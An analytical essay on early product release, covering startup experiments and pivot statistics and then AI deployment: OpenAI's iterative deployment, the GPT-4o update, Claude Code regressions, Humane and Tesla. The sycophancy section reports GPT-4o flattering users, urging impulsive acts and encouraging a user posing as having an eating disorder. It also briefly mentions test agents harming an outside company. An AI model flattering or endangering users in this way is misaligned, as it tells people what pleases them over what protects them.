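An unreliable early version may be worth putting up with if the company learns enough from it to build something better. Advocates of early release promise that startups will find out whether people want their product while they still have enough money to change course.

Researchers could test that promise directly by telling a random half of several hundred startups to release within a month and the other half to wait until the product was finished. They could then compare the two groups a few years later. The best-known trials of startup methods instead tested whether founders do better after learning to reason more carefully about their ideas.

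### Training founders to test their ideas

In 2016, 164 very young startups applied for a free course in Milan that had room for 116. Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues (2020), in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, randomly split the 116 into two groups and gave both ten training sessions. According to Innovation Growth Lab's database of such trials, the sessions were five four-hour lectures and five one-hour meetings with a mentor, spread over four months. Both groups learned to map a business model, interview customers, use an MVP to test whether people would pay, and build a prototype.

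One group also learned to work like scientists. These founders had to explain why their idea should work, make predictions that could prove false, and decide beforehand which results would count against them. A founder who wanted to deliver lunches to offices might predict that at least 20 out of 100 workers would pay a deposit, and agree to drop the idea if fewer did. Founders in the comparison group used the same tools however they liked.

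Over the next nine months, 49% of the scientific group pivoted at least once, compared with 21% of the comparison group. The scientific group was no more likely to earn any revenue, but its revenue came sooner and was higher on average. It was slightly more likely to give up (40% compared with 35%).

With fewer than 60 startups in each group, a gap of five percentage points is only about three startups, so the published abstract says that the scientific group was not more likely to drop out. The researchers were less careful in *Is There a Scientific Formula For Start-up Success?*, a Leaderonomics article for a general audience, where they wrote that founders in the scientific group were more likely "to exit or pivot" from bad ideas.

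Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues repeated the experiment in Milan, Turin and London. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (2024) pools all four trials, which covered 759 firms in total. The Turin trial recruited technology startups, and the London trial also included small established firms. Research assistants phoned the founders about every four weeks, for up to 16 months in Italy and nine in London.

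The table shows how much the scientific training changed two outcomes. The p-value in brackets is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the training had no effect.

| Trial | Firms | Founders who abandoned their idea (percentage points) | Revenue per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 (0.65) | +€10,799 (0.13) |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 (0.04) | +€1,517 (0.14) |
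| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 (0.08) | +€3,254 (0.03) |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 (0.04) | +€12,228 (0.16) |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 (0.001) | +€6,999 (0.03) |

The effect on abandoning ideas is fairly convincing, because it appeared in all three new trials and was similar in size in two of them. Founders in the scientific group also gave up about 2.7 weeks earlier.

The effect on revenue is less certain. An extra €6,999 is large compared with the average firm's revenue of €15,753, but many firms earned nothing and one earned almost €1.5 million. That firm alone raised the average of its group of roughly 380 firms by about €3,900, so the whole gain could depend on a handful of firms.

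Camuffo and colleagues explain the extra quitting by what they call "methodic doubt". In their account, a founder commits to an idea if its chance of success seems high enough, pivots if only her next idea meets that threshold, and quits if neither does. Training raises the threshold. A founder who used to settle for a 30% chance might now insist on 40%, so if her current idea has a 35% chance and her next best has 38%, she quits.

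If the ideas were bad, quitting saved the founders months of work. But nobody can observe how the abandoned ideas would have turned out, and a few may have been good. The higher average revenue is some evidence that the founders chose well, although it is the less certain of the two results.

Part of the gain may also come from changes in recruitment rather than products. *Insights from 132 Startups on the Real Driver of Success* (2026) describes a trial in which, over 64 weeks, founders with this kind of training relied less on technical co-founders and personal connections and recruited more people with management or industry experience.

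### How the finding on pivots changed

In the first trial, scientific training led to more pivots. A working paper on the pooled trials, *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making: Large Scale Replication and Extension*, reported that the training led to fewer pivots and that pivoting less was associated with higher performance. In the published version, the training made founders more likely to pivot a few times and less likely to pivot many times or not at all.

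The published results are a little weaker than that summary suggests. Scientific training raised the chance of pivoting exactly once by 8.3 percentage points and lowered the chance of pivoting more than twice by 3.7 points. It had no clear effect on the chance of pivoting exactly twice or never, or on the average number of pivots.

Camuffo and colleagues say the first trial missed this pattern because few of its firms pivoted more than once. That is plausible, but even in the pooled sample fewer than 50 firms pivoted more than twice. The researchers also came up with their explanation after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested in a new trial where researchers predict the pattern in advance.

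These trials show that founders make different decisions, and perhaps better ones, when they know what they are testing and what would change their minds. They don't show that releasing early helps, because both groups learned to use MVPs and the researchers didn't tell either group to release sooner.

A founder can test an idea without selling anything unfinished. One man in the London trial sold consumer electronics and believed that his customers didn't care about technical details. He predicted that memory cards would sell better if he advertised them as the right card for a particular device. He tested this by changing only the advertising. The cards did sell better, and they came to make up a third of his business.

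### Growth after A/B testing

A/B tests are closer to early release, because a company runs them on a product that people are already using. Koning, Hasan and Chatterji (2019), in *Experimentation and Startup Performance*, tracked 35,918 technology startups every week from April 2015 to July 2018. They used one database to find when each startup's website began using A/B testing software, and another for estimates of the site's page views.

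Startups that used A/B testing software had 280% more page views than those that didn't, mostly because successful companies are more likely to run A/B tests. When the researchers compared each startup's page views before and after it adopted the software, the difference was 46%. It fell to about 12% when they controlled for other technology the startup was adopting at the same time, and to 8.5% when they also controlled for how fast the startup was already growing.

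Even the smallest estimate could be too high, because the researchers didn't assign the software to startups at random. A startup that has just hired a good marketing manager might begin A/B testing and advertise more in the same month. But page views had not been rising before startups adopted the software, and the researchers found no similar gain when startups adopted an online font library, which shouldn't affect growth much.

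The published version of *Experimentation and Start-up Performance* (Koning, Hasan and Chatterji, 2022) puts the improvement at 30% to 100% after a year of use, while the working paper put it at roughly 8%. Such a wide gap suggests that the estimate depends heavily on the method, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

The youngest startups seem to gain least from A/B testing, though they most need to learn whether anybody wants their product. In the working paper, page views rose clearly only at companies more than about five years old. The youngest, about two years old, appeared to do slightly worse with the software, though this could be chance. They were also more likely to end up with no page views, which the researchers interpret as failing faster.

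A/B tests need a lot of users, which may be part of the reason. By the usual statistical standards, a company needs about 8,000 visitors for each version to detect a rise in the sign-up rate from 5% to 6%. A startup with 500 visitors a week would need more than seven months to run that test, and could learn more by talking to 20 visitors.

Only about 17% of startups tried the software at some point in the three years, and about 8% were using it in a typical week. When the most popular tool, Optimizely, ended its free plan in December 2017, hundreds of startups dropped it, which suggests they didn't think what they were learning was worth much money.

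### What startups do with MVPs and pivots

Founders who release an MVP don't always run the kind of experiment Ries had in mind. For *The entrepreneurial logic of startup software development*, Nguyen-Duc, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2021) interviewed people at 40 software startups and identified 621 events in the development of their products. They sorted the reasoning behind these events into two kinds, "causal" and "effectual". In causal reasoning, a team picks a goal and then finds the resources to reach it. In effectual reasoning, a team starts from the resources it has and asks what it could do with them and how large a loss it could bear.

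Decisions about MVPs and technical debt tended to be effectual, starting from the resources at hand, while decisions about testing tended to be causal, starting from a goal. An effectual team might release a booking app because it already has most of the code and can spare three weeks. This is a sensible way to limit losses, but the team may not have decided what it wants to learn. In that case, it won't know whether 40 sign-ups is a good result.

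Founders can explain their decisions in interviews, but people often remember their past choices as more deliberate than they were. The study also doesn't show which kind of reasoning produced better companies. Nguyen-Duc and colleagues cite a larger survey by Pantiuchina and colleagues, which found that 1,256 startups relied more on practices that increase speed than on those that protect quality. This fits the critics' suspicion that many startups copy the fast part of the method and neglect the careful part.

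Pivots are also more gradual than the usual stories suggest. In *What is a pivot?*, Kirtley and O'Mahony (2023) followed seven young energy and clean-technology firms and examined 93 decisions at which the firms could have changed their strategy. The firms usually kept it. They changed it only after new information contradicted or added to what they believed, and even then they tended to add or drop one part at a time. A pivot was the result of several such changes.

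A company can pivot so gradually that nobody there could say which day it happened. For example, a company that makes batteries for electric buses might learn that hospitals need backup power, take on one hospital as a customer, hire a salesperson who knows hospitals, and stop bidding for bus contracts a year later.

This supports the advocates' view that companies change direction because they learn something, but it also makes pivots hard to count. Camuffo and colleagues recorded a radical pivot whenever a founder reported a major change in the product's main benefit or its intended customers. The battery company might have reported one pivot, two or none, depending on when the research assistant called. Seven firms can't show how often pivots happen elsewhere, and a hardware company can't change its product as cheaply as a company that runs a website.

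### The claim that one or two pivots are best

The best-known statistics about pivots come from a report that Startup Genome (2011) released on 28 May 2011. According to the report, startups that pivot once or twice raise 2.5 times more money, have 3.6 times better user growth, and are 52% less likely to expand too soon than startups that pivot more than twice or not at all.

Fortune published the figures three days later in *The Startup Genome Project* (2011), and people still cite them. IdeaProof, a website for people with business ideas, presents the first two as a "verified answer" and credits them to "Forbes/HBR 2025".

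The figures came from a survey that the project announced in February 2011 and that more than 650 internet startups chose to fill in. Steve Blank had worked with the project and admired it. In *Tune In, Turn On, Drop Out*, Blank (2011) called it a "landmark study" but said its methodology was "still shaky".

Shortly afterwards, Smart Bear's *Point/Counter-Point* objected that the survey covered only companies that still existed. This causes survivor bias, the error of drawing conclusions from those who came through while ignoring those who didn't. Suppose 100 startups pivot and 100 don't, with these results:

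| | Pivoted | Did not pivot |
|---|---|---|
| Thriving | 10 | 20 |
| Surviving modestly | 5 | 40 |
| Closed | 85 | 40 |

A survey can reach only the companies that are still open. Of those, 10 of the 15 that pivoted are thriving (67%), compared with 20 of the 60 that didn't pivot (33%). Among all the startups, including those that closed, the ones that pivoted were half as likely to thrive as the others, but the survey makes them seem twice as likely.

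The same error affects lists of famous companies that pivoted. *Do Pivots Matter?* (Blank, 2014) discussed pivots among startups worth over a billion dollars. A reader replied that such companies are outliers and that the data would be worthless without a wider range of outcomes.

A Smart Bear also complained that the Startup Genome team had run a huge number of comparisons and published only the statistically significant ones, sometimes at a confidence level of only 90% or 80%. At the 80% level, 100 comparisons between unrelated things will produce about 20 "significant" results.

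Replying for the team, Ron Berman, one of the report's authors, conceded that survivor bias "may indeed be a valid issue" and that some results might be wrong. He thought the team had partly dealt with the bias by measuring how far each startup had progressed for its age, since startups that were about to die would show up as slow. This helps account for companies that are failing slowly, but it still leaves out those that had already closed.

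Even a perfect sample wouldn't show that pivoting caused the success. A startup that has raised a lot of money can afford to pivot, while one that has run out of money closes instead. Age could also matter, because a three-month-old company has had little time to pivot or raise money.

The pooled trials offer a rough check, because the researchers enrolled firms before knowing which would survive. Across the 759 firms, revenue had a correlation of 0.00 with pivoting exactly once and −0.02 with pivoting exactly twice. Within the scientific group, founders who pivoted did better if they pivoted only once, but the comparison group showed no such link. If one pivot were good for a company in itself, both groups should have shown it. These results don't refute the 2011 figures, which measured funding and user growth rather than revenue in the first year or so, but they give founders no reason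 to aim for a particular number of pivots.

Startup Genome has since used a better design for *What Makes a Startup Succeed?*, surveying 10,500 startups while they were less than four years old and later checking which had reached a $50 million valuation. Startup Genome criticises research that asks executives of successful companies what they are focusing on now and presents the answers as advice for beginners.

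### What a pivot costs existing customers

A pivot that saves a company can hurt customers of the product the company drops. They may have paid for a year in advance, trained their staff, or built their own work around the product. It may disappear if it runs on the company's computers, while a copy on the customers' own computers may keep working but receive no more patches.

The trials measured revenue, pivots and abandoned ideas, and Koning and colleagues measured page views and product launches. None of these outcomes includes customers' losses, so a pivot that doubled a startup's revenue but stranded 300 customers would count only as a success.

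Advice to founders treats customers mainly as an audience to manage. First Round Review warns that "half-pivots confuse customers" and recommends a change large enough to seem intentional. A larger change may help the company, but a customer who relies on the old product would often prefer the half-pivot, because it might keep that product running.

When a product closes, its customers' losses can be large compared with what the startup earned. Suppose 300 small businesses each pay $20 a month for an invoicing program, and each needs ten hours to re-enter its records somewhere else when the program closes. At $30 an hour, together they lose $90,000 of working time, as much as they paid the startup in 15 months. If the startup lets them download their records in a format other programs can read, and this cuts the work to two hours each, the loss falls to $18,000.

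Customers lose least if the company pivots before many of them depend on the product. This is another reason to test demand with an advertisement, a video or a deposit, since people who have only joined a waiting list have no records to move.

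## What AI companies find out only after release

A waiting list can show demand for an AI product, but not what the product will do once millions of people use it. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, argues that nobody can learn this fully in advance. It therefore follows a policy of iterative deployment, releasing successive AI systems to the public to learn from their use.

OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) gives two reasons for releasing AI systems while the company is still learning how people use them. One is that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because the company can't predict all the ways people will use or abuse its technology. The other is that society needs time to adjust to more capable AI, and people can discuss a technology better once they have used it. OpenAI had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it, so it was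 proposing to learn from use as well as from testing.

OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to expect a sudden leap from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. It now expects a long series of gradually more useful systems, and it expects to learn from each one how to make the next one safe. If this assumption holds, OpenAI concludes, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

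The two reasons for release, the limits of laboratory testing and society's need to adjust, require very different numbers of users. Ten thousand varied users might be enough to show how people misuse a chatbot, but society can't adjust to a chatbot that only ten thousand people have. The need to adjust is therefore a reason for a wide release even when the company has nothing left to learn, while the limits of laboratory testing are a reason for one only if a smaller group of users would miss something important.

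The assumption of gradual progress also matters because lessons from one system are less useful if the next one behaves differently. OpenAI accepts that these lessons are "useful but not definitive" and that it may have to limit some future models to trusted users. Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, restates the policy in *Our principles* and says the company doesn't intend it as its only safety strategy.

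OpenAI traces the policy to GPT-2, a language model that it at first held back in 2019 for fear of misuse. Altman calls that fear "misplaced" in retrospect. A year before he said this, OpenAI described GPT-2 in similar terms, and Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, accused it of rewriting its history, Fortune (2025) reported. He thought the company was leaning towards releasing models unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, as four versions of increasing size over about nine months. Nothing terrible happened, but this doesn't show that the caution was a mistake, since it delayed the full release by only a few months.

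A contributor to The Hill imagined a drug company defending a drug with known safety problems in OpenAI's words, and pointed out that real drug companies must make a case for safety before they sell anything. Drug companies also learn from use, but they start with a few dozen volunteers whom doctors watch closely, and move on to thousands before the drug goes on sale. The comparison therefore doesn't refute OpenAI's point about laboratories, but it raises the question of why the learning has to take place among the general public. Most chatbot updates can do far less harm than a drug, so years of trials would be excessive, but it would be reasonable to run a short trial with volunteers.

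### Why AI is hard to test in advance

A form with ten yes-or-no boxes has 1,024 combinations of answers, and a computer can try them all. A chatbot accepts whatever people type, and even a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^60 sequences of twenty words. Testers can try only a tiny sample of these, drawn from what they think of typing.

A chatbot can also answer the same question differently each time, because it usually picks its words partly at random. If it goes wrong once in 100 tries, a tester who asks once has a 99% chance of missing the fault. She would have to ask about 300 times for a 95% chance of seeing it.

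Updating an AI model makes its old test results less useful. Engineers train a model partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it to produce more of the high-scoring ones, so a change in the scoring can alter the model's behaviour on subjects the engineers weren't considering. August and Niculescu's release model assumes that repairs never introduce new bugs, which is even less realistic for a chatbot than for an ordinary program.

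Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models, can also hide unreliable behaviour. They usually report how often a model is right on a single try, or at least once in several tries. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how often models are right on every try. Its 544 questions are easy for people and come in 136 groups of four closely related questions. One question asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Eighteen models answered each question six times.

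Suppose a model gets five of its six attempts at a question right. Its single-try score is 83%. In any four of the six attempts, at least one is right, so it scores 100% on a measure that rewards the best answer. The chance that four randomly chosen attempts are all right is

C(5,4) / C(6,4) = 5/15 = 33%

where C(5,4) is the number of ways to choose four attempts from the five correct ones, and C(6,4) the number of ways to choose four from all six. The same six answers therefore make the model look perfect, fairly good or poor.

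The strictest measure that Kelly and colleagues used requires 16 correct answers in a row, four for each of the four questions in a group. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged only 86% on this measure. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was about 7 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29 points behind on the strictest measure.

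If a model that is right 97% of the time made its mistakes independently, it would get all 16 attempts right only 61% of the time. The best models did better than that because their mistakes cluster on certain questions. Across the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right.

Testers can easily catch a mistake that a model makes every time if they ask the right question, but a very similar question may not reveal it. In one group of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three questions produced 11 wrong answers in 324 attempts, so a tester who had tried only those three would have thought the models were reliable.

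These scores don't show how often models fail at everyday tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already answered wrong. They also don't show that people are more consistent than models, because people tried only one question from each group, once each. People got 91% right, even though the researchers had dropped the questions that people found hardest.

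### Flattery in ChatGPT

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company had made. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Safety tests focused on harm by malicious users but also covered questions about suicide and health. Experienced staff talked to the model, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test.

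The automated tests looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it went with the users.

OpenAI thinks that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, combined to cause the problem. One of them rewarded the model for answers that got a thumbs-up from users. People may give a thumbs-up to an agreeable answer even if a more critical one would have helped them more. The A/B test had the same weakness, because it also measured what users liked. In Ries's terms, the company built and measured but learned the wrong lesson from the results.

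OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours and was complete roughly five days after the release began.

Those five days affected many people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the flattery, says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If the flattery seriously harmed only one weekly user in a million, that would be 500 people. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that when one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement, ChatGPT replied with sayings that celebrated hunger.

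OpenAI could have found this fault with far fewer users, since one person asking the right question was enough to expose it. A larger A/B test would have made the company more confident in a misleading result. OpenAI lacked a test of whether the model would agree with someone who was wrong or in danger.

The hard part was thinking of such a test. OpenAI says people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier. This supports its claim that nobody can predict how people will use AI, but people were already asking the old version for this advice. The company could have learned what to test from how they used it, then tried the new version on volunteers. It has since said it plans to ask for volunteers before some releases.

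OpenAI also didn't announce the update, because it expected the change to be subtle. A user who noticed that ChatGPT had become unusually enthusiastic about her plans had no way of knowing that the update was the reason.

### Three faults in Claude Code

Claude Code is a tool with which programmers have Anthropic's AI model, Claude, write and change software. In March and April 2026 many customers complained that it had become worse. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported the complaints on 14 April. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later traced them to three separate changes:

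| Change | What went wrong | Released | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude thinks less by default | Customers found it less intelligent | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Claude's old reasoning is deleted after an hour's break | The deletion repeated at every later step | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Claude writes shorter messages | The quality of its code fell | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

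Anthropic reduced how much Claude thought because it sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In the company's own tests, the new setting made Claude much faster and only slightly less intelligent. But customers told the company that they would rather wait for better answers.

When a model thinks less, its average score can understate how much reliability it loses. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the thinking effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its single-try score fell by about 5 percentage points, but its score for getting every try right fell by 17. The model and tasks were different from those in Claude Code, so this result can't show what happened there.

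Anthropic could have found out which setting its customers preferred by having 400 of them, chosen at random, try both, without involving the rest. The estimated share preferring each setting would have been accurate to within about five percentage points.

Claude normally keeps its reasoning so that it can see later why it made each change. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. An ordinary programming mistake, which was hard to catch, caused the deletion to repeat for the rest of the session, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive.

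The change passed human and AI reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments then made the fault hard to reproduce inside the company, and finding the cause took over a week. This case supports OpenAI's view of laboratories better than the flattery case does, because Anthropic tested seriously and still missed the fault.

Even so, a few thousand customers would probably have been enough to trigger the fault, since anybody who went to lunch in the middle of a task could have done so. Recognising it was harder, because Anthropic at first couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in customer feedback. A staged release would have helped by letting the company compare customers with and without the change. If 2% of customers normally complain in a given week and the fault raises this to 4%, two groups of 2,000 would produce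 about 40 and 80 complaints, a difference too large to be chance.

Anthropic had tested the instruction to write less internally for several weeks, but it found the damage only when it ran broader tests during its investigation, one of which showed a 3% drop. No customer could have detected a drop that small from her own work. If it meant that Claude completed 77% of tasks instead of 80%, a company would need to run about 3,000 tasks on each version to detect the difference reliably. A computer can do that overnight, so finding this fault didn't require customers.

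Anthropic says that customers who sent reports or posted reproducible examples made it possible to find and fix the problems. It also believes the repeated deletion made some customers reach their usage limits faster than expected, so they got less work from Claude for the same subscription. On 23 April it compensated all subscribers by resetting their usage limits. Most buyers of faulty software never get compensation, but the reset gave customers who had written detailed reports no more than those who had noticed nothing.

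### The Humane Ai Pin

OpenAI and Anthropic could undo their changes because the software ran on their own computers or updated itself. A company that sells a device has fewer options. Humane, a San Francisco startup, began shipping its Ai Pin in April 2024. People wore the small gadget on their clothes, spoke to it, and used it to project text onto their hands. According to Gruber (2025), the cheapest version cost $700, plus a compulsory $24 a month.

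Marques Brownlee, a popular reviewer, called Humane's AI Pin one of the worst products he had ever reviewed. When Humane closed, Fortune (2025) reported that he had found the device slow and unreliable, with a terrible battery.

Humane's founders can't have been very surprised. A New York Times investigation, reprinted in The Star's *‘This is going to be painful’* (2024), found that they had warned employees days beforehand that the reviews might be disappointing. Daring Fireball's *The New York Times* (2024) quotes a passage in which many current and former employees said the founders had disregarded warnings about the battery. Humane also dismissed a senior engineer who had questioned whether the product would be ready by April. Imran Chaudhri, one of the founders, replied that the company encouraged employees to give feedback.

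Executives often chilled the pin on ice packs before showing it to investors to make it last longer, according to three people whose accounts Inverse repeats. Inverse's reviewer tried the pin in the weeks before its launch and found that it overheated and had a weak battery.

Bethany Bongiorno, the other founder, said after the reviews that a company doesn't know everything before it launches. This is true, and close to OpenAI's argument, but it doesn't excuse the heat or the battery. Humane didn't need paying customers to discover those problems, because its staff knew about them and a handful of reviewers noticed them within weeks.

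After the launch, Humane (2024) thanked early customers for their feedback and said its priorities were battery life and heat, followed by slow responses and accuracy. It improved the accuracy of some features that same week through its own servers. Fixing a defective battery requires more than software, which can only extend battery life slightly.

Humane soon warned owners about a defective battery in the pin's charging case. It said that cells from one supplier might catch fire, and offered owners two free months of the subscription. BGR objected in *Is The Humane Ai Pin About To Be Hit With A Recall?* that the offer did nothing about the case. On 31 October 2024 Humane recalled about 10,500 cases, according to *Humane Recalls Charge Case Accessory for Ai Pin* (2024), a notice from the CPSC, the US product safety regulator. One case had overheated and melted, but nobody was hurt.

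A smaller trial would probably not have revealed this fault. With 100 customers, it would have had about a 1% chance of including the one case that melted. More thorough checks of the supplier's cells might have revealed it, but those are a laboratory's job, however many customers a trial includes.

In February 2025 Humane sold many of its assets to HP and gave owners less than two weeks' notice that their pins would stop working. On 28 February it disconnected the pins from its servers and deleted customers' data. Its refund policy, quoted by Digital Trends, covered only pins shipped since 15 November. A customer who bought a pin in April 2024 and paid the monthly charge throughout would have spent about $940 for ten months of use and received no refund. The remedy for the recalled cases is no longer available either, and the regulator now tells owners to throw the cases away.

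Consumer Reports' *Should Humane’s Asset Sale Orphan an IoT Device?* remarks that buyers probably didn't expect Humane's AI Pin to stop working after a few months. Advocates of early release say early adopters put up with faults in return for a product that keeps improving. Humane's customers put up with the faults, but the company closed before they got much in return.

### Tesla's beta on public roads

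Humane's mistakes mostly hurt its own customers, but Tesla's tests of driver assistance on public roads also put at risk people who never bought a Tesla. In October 2020, Tesla released Full Self-Driving Beta to a small group of owners. The program steers, brakes and turns on city streets while the driver watches and remains responsible. By the end of 2022, the beta was open to every owner in the United States and Canada who had bought Full Self-Driving, which by then cost $15,000.

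In October 2021, Tesla's own testers found a problem with left turns in version 10.3, and the company briefly delayed the release to fix it. The testers missed another fault, which caused false collision warnings and sometimes made cars brake for no reason. Drivers reported it within hours. According to the recall report for 11,704 cars that Tesla filed with the US road safety regulator, the company withdrew the version and began sending out a corrected one about two days after the release. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, defended the public beta by saying that no in-house testing could cover every combination of hardware and conditions.

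He may have been right about that, but finding the fault didn't require nearly 12,000 cars. If the drivers of all those cars reported it within hours, a tenth as many drivers would probably have reported it within a day or two. The other nine-tenths of the cars would then never have braked without warning in front of other people.

Another problem with Tesla's beta was a feature the company had designed itself, so it didn't need users to discover it. From October 2020, the beta could let a car roll slowly through some stop signs if the driver had chosen a setting that allowed it and the road seemed clear. The regulator objected, and in early 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars and switched the feature off with a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes caused by the feature, which had been in use on public roads for over a year.

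Drivers could at least tell from the word "beta" that the software was unfinished. Pedestrians at a crossing had no such warning and no way to refuse, so the drivers' consent alone doesn't make the test acceptable. A smaller release is preferable because it exposes fewer pedestrians, but those pedestrians still haven't agreed to take part. In 2024 Tesla replaced "Beta" in the software's name with "Supervised", which is more useful to drivers because it describes what they have to do.

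### Whether "AI can make mistakes" is disclosure

Chatbots usually come with a short warning. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that the chatbot can make mistakes and asks them to check important information. The company wrote in 2023 that it tried to be as open as possible about inaccuracy when people signed up, and that it still had much to do to teach the public about the limits of its tools.

Such a warning is true, and people can learn from it that they shouldn't rely on an answer merely because a computer produced it. For faults the company hasn't found yet, a general warning may be the best anyone can give.

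Such a warning is much less adequate for faults that the company knows about, such as the lost invoices in the earlier accounting example. If the warning never changes, people also can't learn from it that the product has changed. The same notice could have appeared under ChatGPT before, during and after the sycophantic update. It would not have addressed the problem either, since flattery can do harm without containing factual errors. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations, which is much closer to the release notes that came with boxed software.

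People who follow a general warning to check a product's answers lose much of its benefit. Suppose a chatbot saves an office worker ten minutes on each of 100 tasks, and checking an answer takes eight minutes. If she checks everything, she spends 800 of the 1,000 minutes she saved. If the company told her that the chatbot was much less reliable at reading pictures, and only 20 of her tasks involved pictures, she could check those in 160 minutes and glance at the rest.

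Companies could often give that kind of information. Kelly and colleagues found that the nine best models were right every time on 83% to 97% of the groups of text questions, but on only 64% to 89% of the groups with pictures. A notice that the model often miscounts objects in photographs would be no longer than the present one.

The chatbot could also express doubt in the answer itself, where it would be most useful, but it usually doesn't. Kelly and colleagues found that when models answered incorrectly, Anthropic's hedged or offered alternatives 39% of the time, Google's 14% and OpenAI's 7%. The researchers didn't check how often the models hedged when they were right, so even the 39% figure doesn't show that readers could use hedging to spot mistakes.

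Specific disclosure has limits too. When Anthropic reduced Claude's default level of thinking, it explained this in a message inside the program, and later made the setting easier to see and change. Most customers kept the new default, presumably including many who would have preferred the old one. A company that knows this can't assume that customers have chosen a change just because it was explained to them.

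Finally, a notice that a chatbot can make mistakes reaches only the person using it. If a letting agent asks a chatbot to summarise a lease and passes the summary on, the tenant who relies on it may never see the notice or learn that an AI wrote the summary.

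## How AI products are tested and held back before wide release

A company can decide how thoroughly to test an AI model and how many people get it first, even though it can't warn everyone who might rely on it. The largest AI companies put a new model through several steps between training and general release. In 2026 they stopped or slowed some models partway through this process.

The table lists the usual steps. Companies overlap them, skip some for small updates, and may send a model back to an earlier one.

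| Step | Who uses the model | What the company can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | Researchers and automated test programs | Whether the model fails tests that somebody has thought of |
| Internal use | The company's staff | How it behaves in real work |
| Outside testing | Specialists from other organisations | What the company's staff overlooked |
| Limited access | Chosen customers | How it does on jobs outside the company |
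| Staged release | A growing share of the public | Common faults and unexpected uses |
| General release | Anybody | Rare faults |

Internal tests measure what a model can do as well as how it behaves. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Such a model is working properly, but people could misuse it to do great damage, so OpenAI required stronger safeguards.

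Researchers run such tests in sandboxes, computing environments separated from other systems. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing harmed an outside company, according to a column in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* series, so a model can affect the public before its release. OpenAI now monitors all internal use of models that have access to tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

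Letting a company's own staff use a model is also a kind of release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats it as a separate stage with its own monitoring and tests of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

Outside testers have recently begun working in AI companies' offices. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols cover secure on-site workspaces, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, and when the assessors may publish. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

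Anthropic's own reports run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written in an essay that such reports aren't enough because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Outsiders who aren't embedded in a company have little to go on. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on how much they disclose, fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, according to an earlier column in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* series. Embedded testers have more access, but they work at the company's invitation, and a company that disliked their findings could decline to invite them back.

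Companies keep monitoring a model after release so that they can withdraw it if it causes problems, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. But if people have downloaded a model, the company can publish a better one but can't take back the copies.

### Failures too rare for tests to find

Suppose a company runs 10,000 test conversations that are a fair sample of what users will ask, and the model gets through all of them without a failure. If the model fails in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of a clean result is

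(1 − p)^10,000

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. A model with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such test runs, so the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000.

At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would still mean 30,000 failures a day. The true number might be zero, but the company can't tell from these tests.

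More tests lower the limit, which is always about 3 divided by the number of tests:

| Tests without a failure | Highest likely failure rate | Failures a day in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

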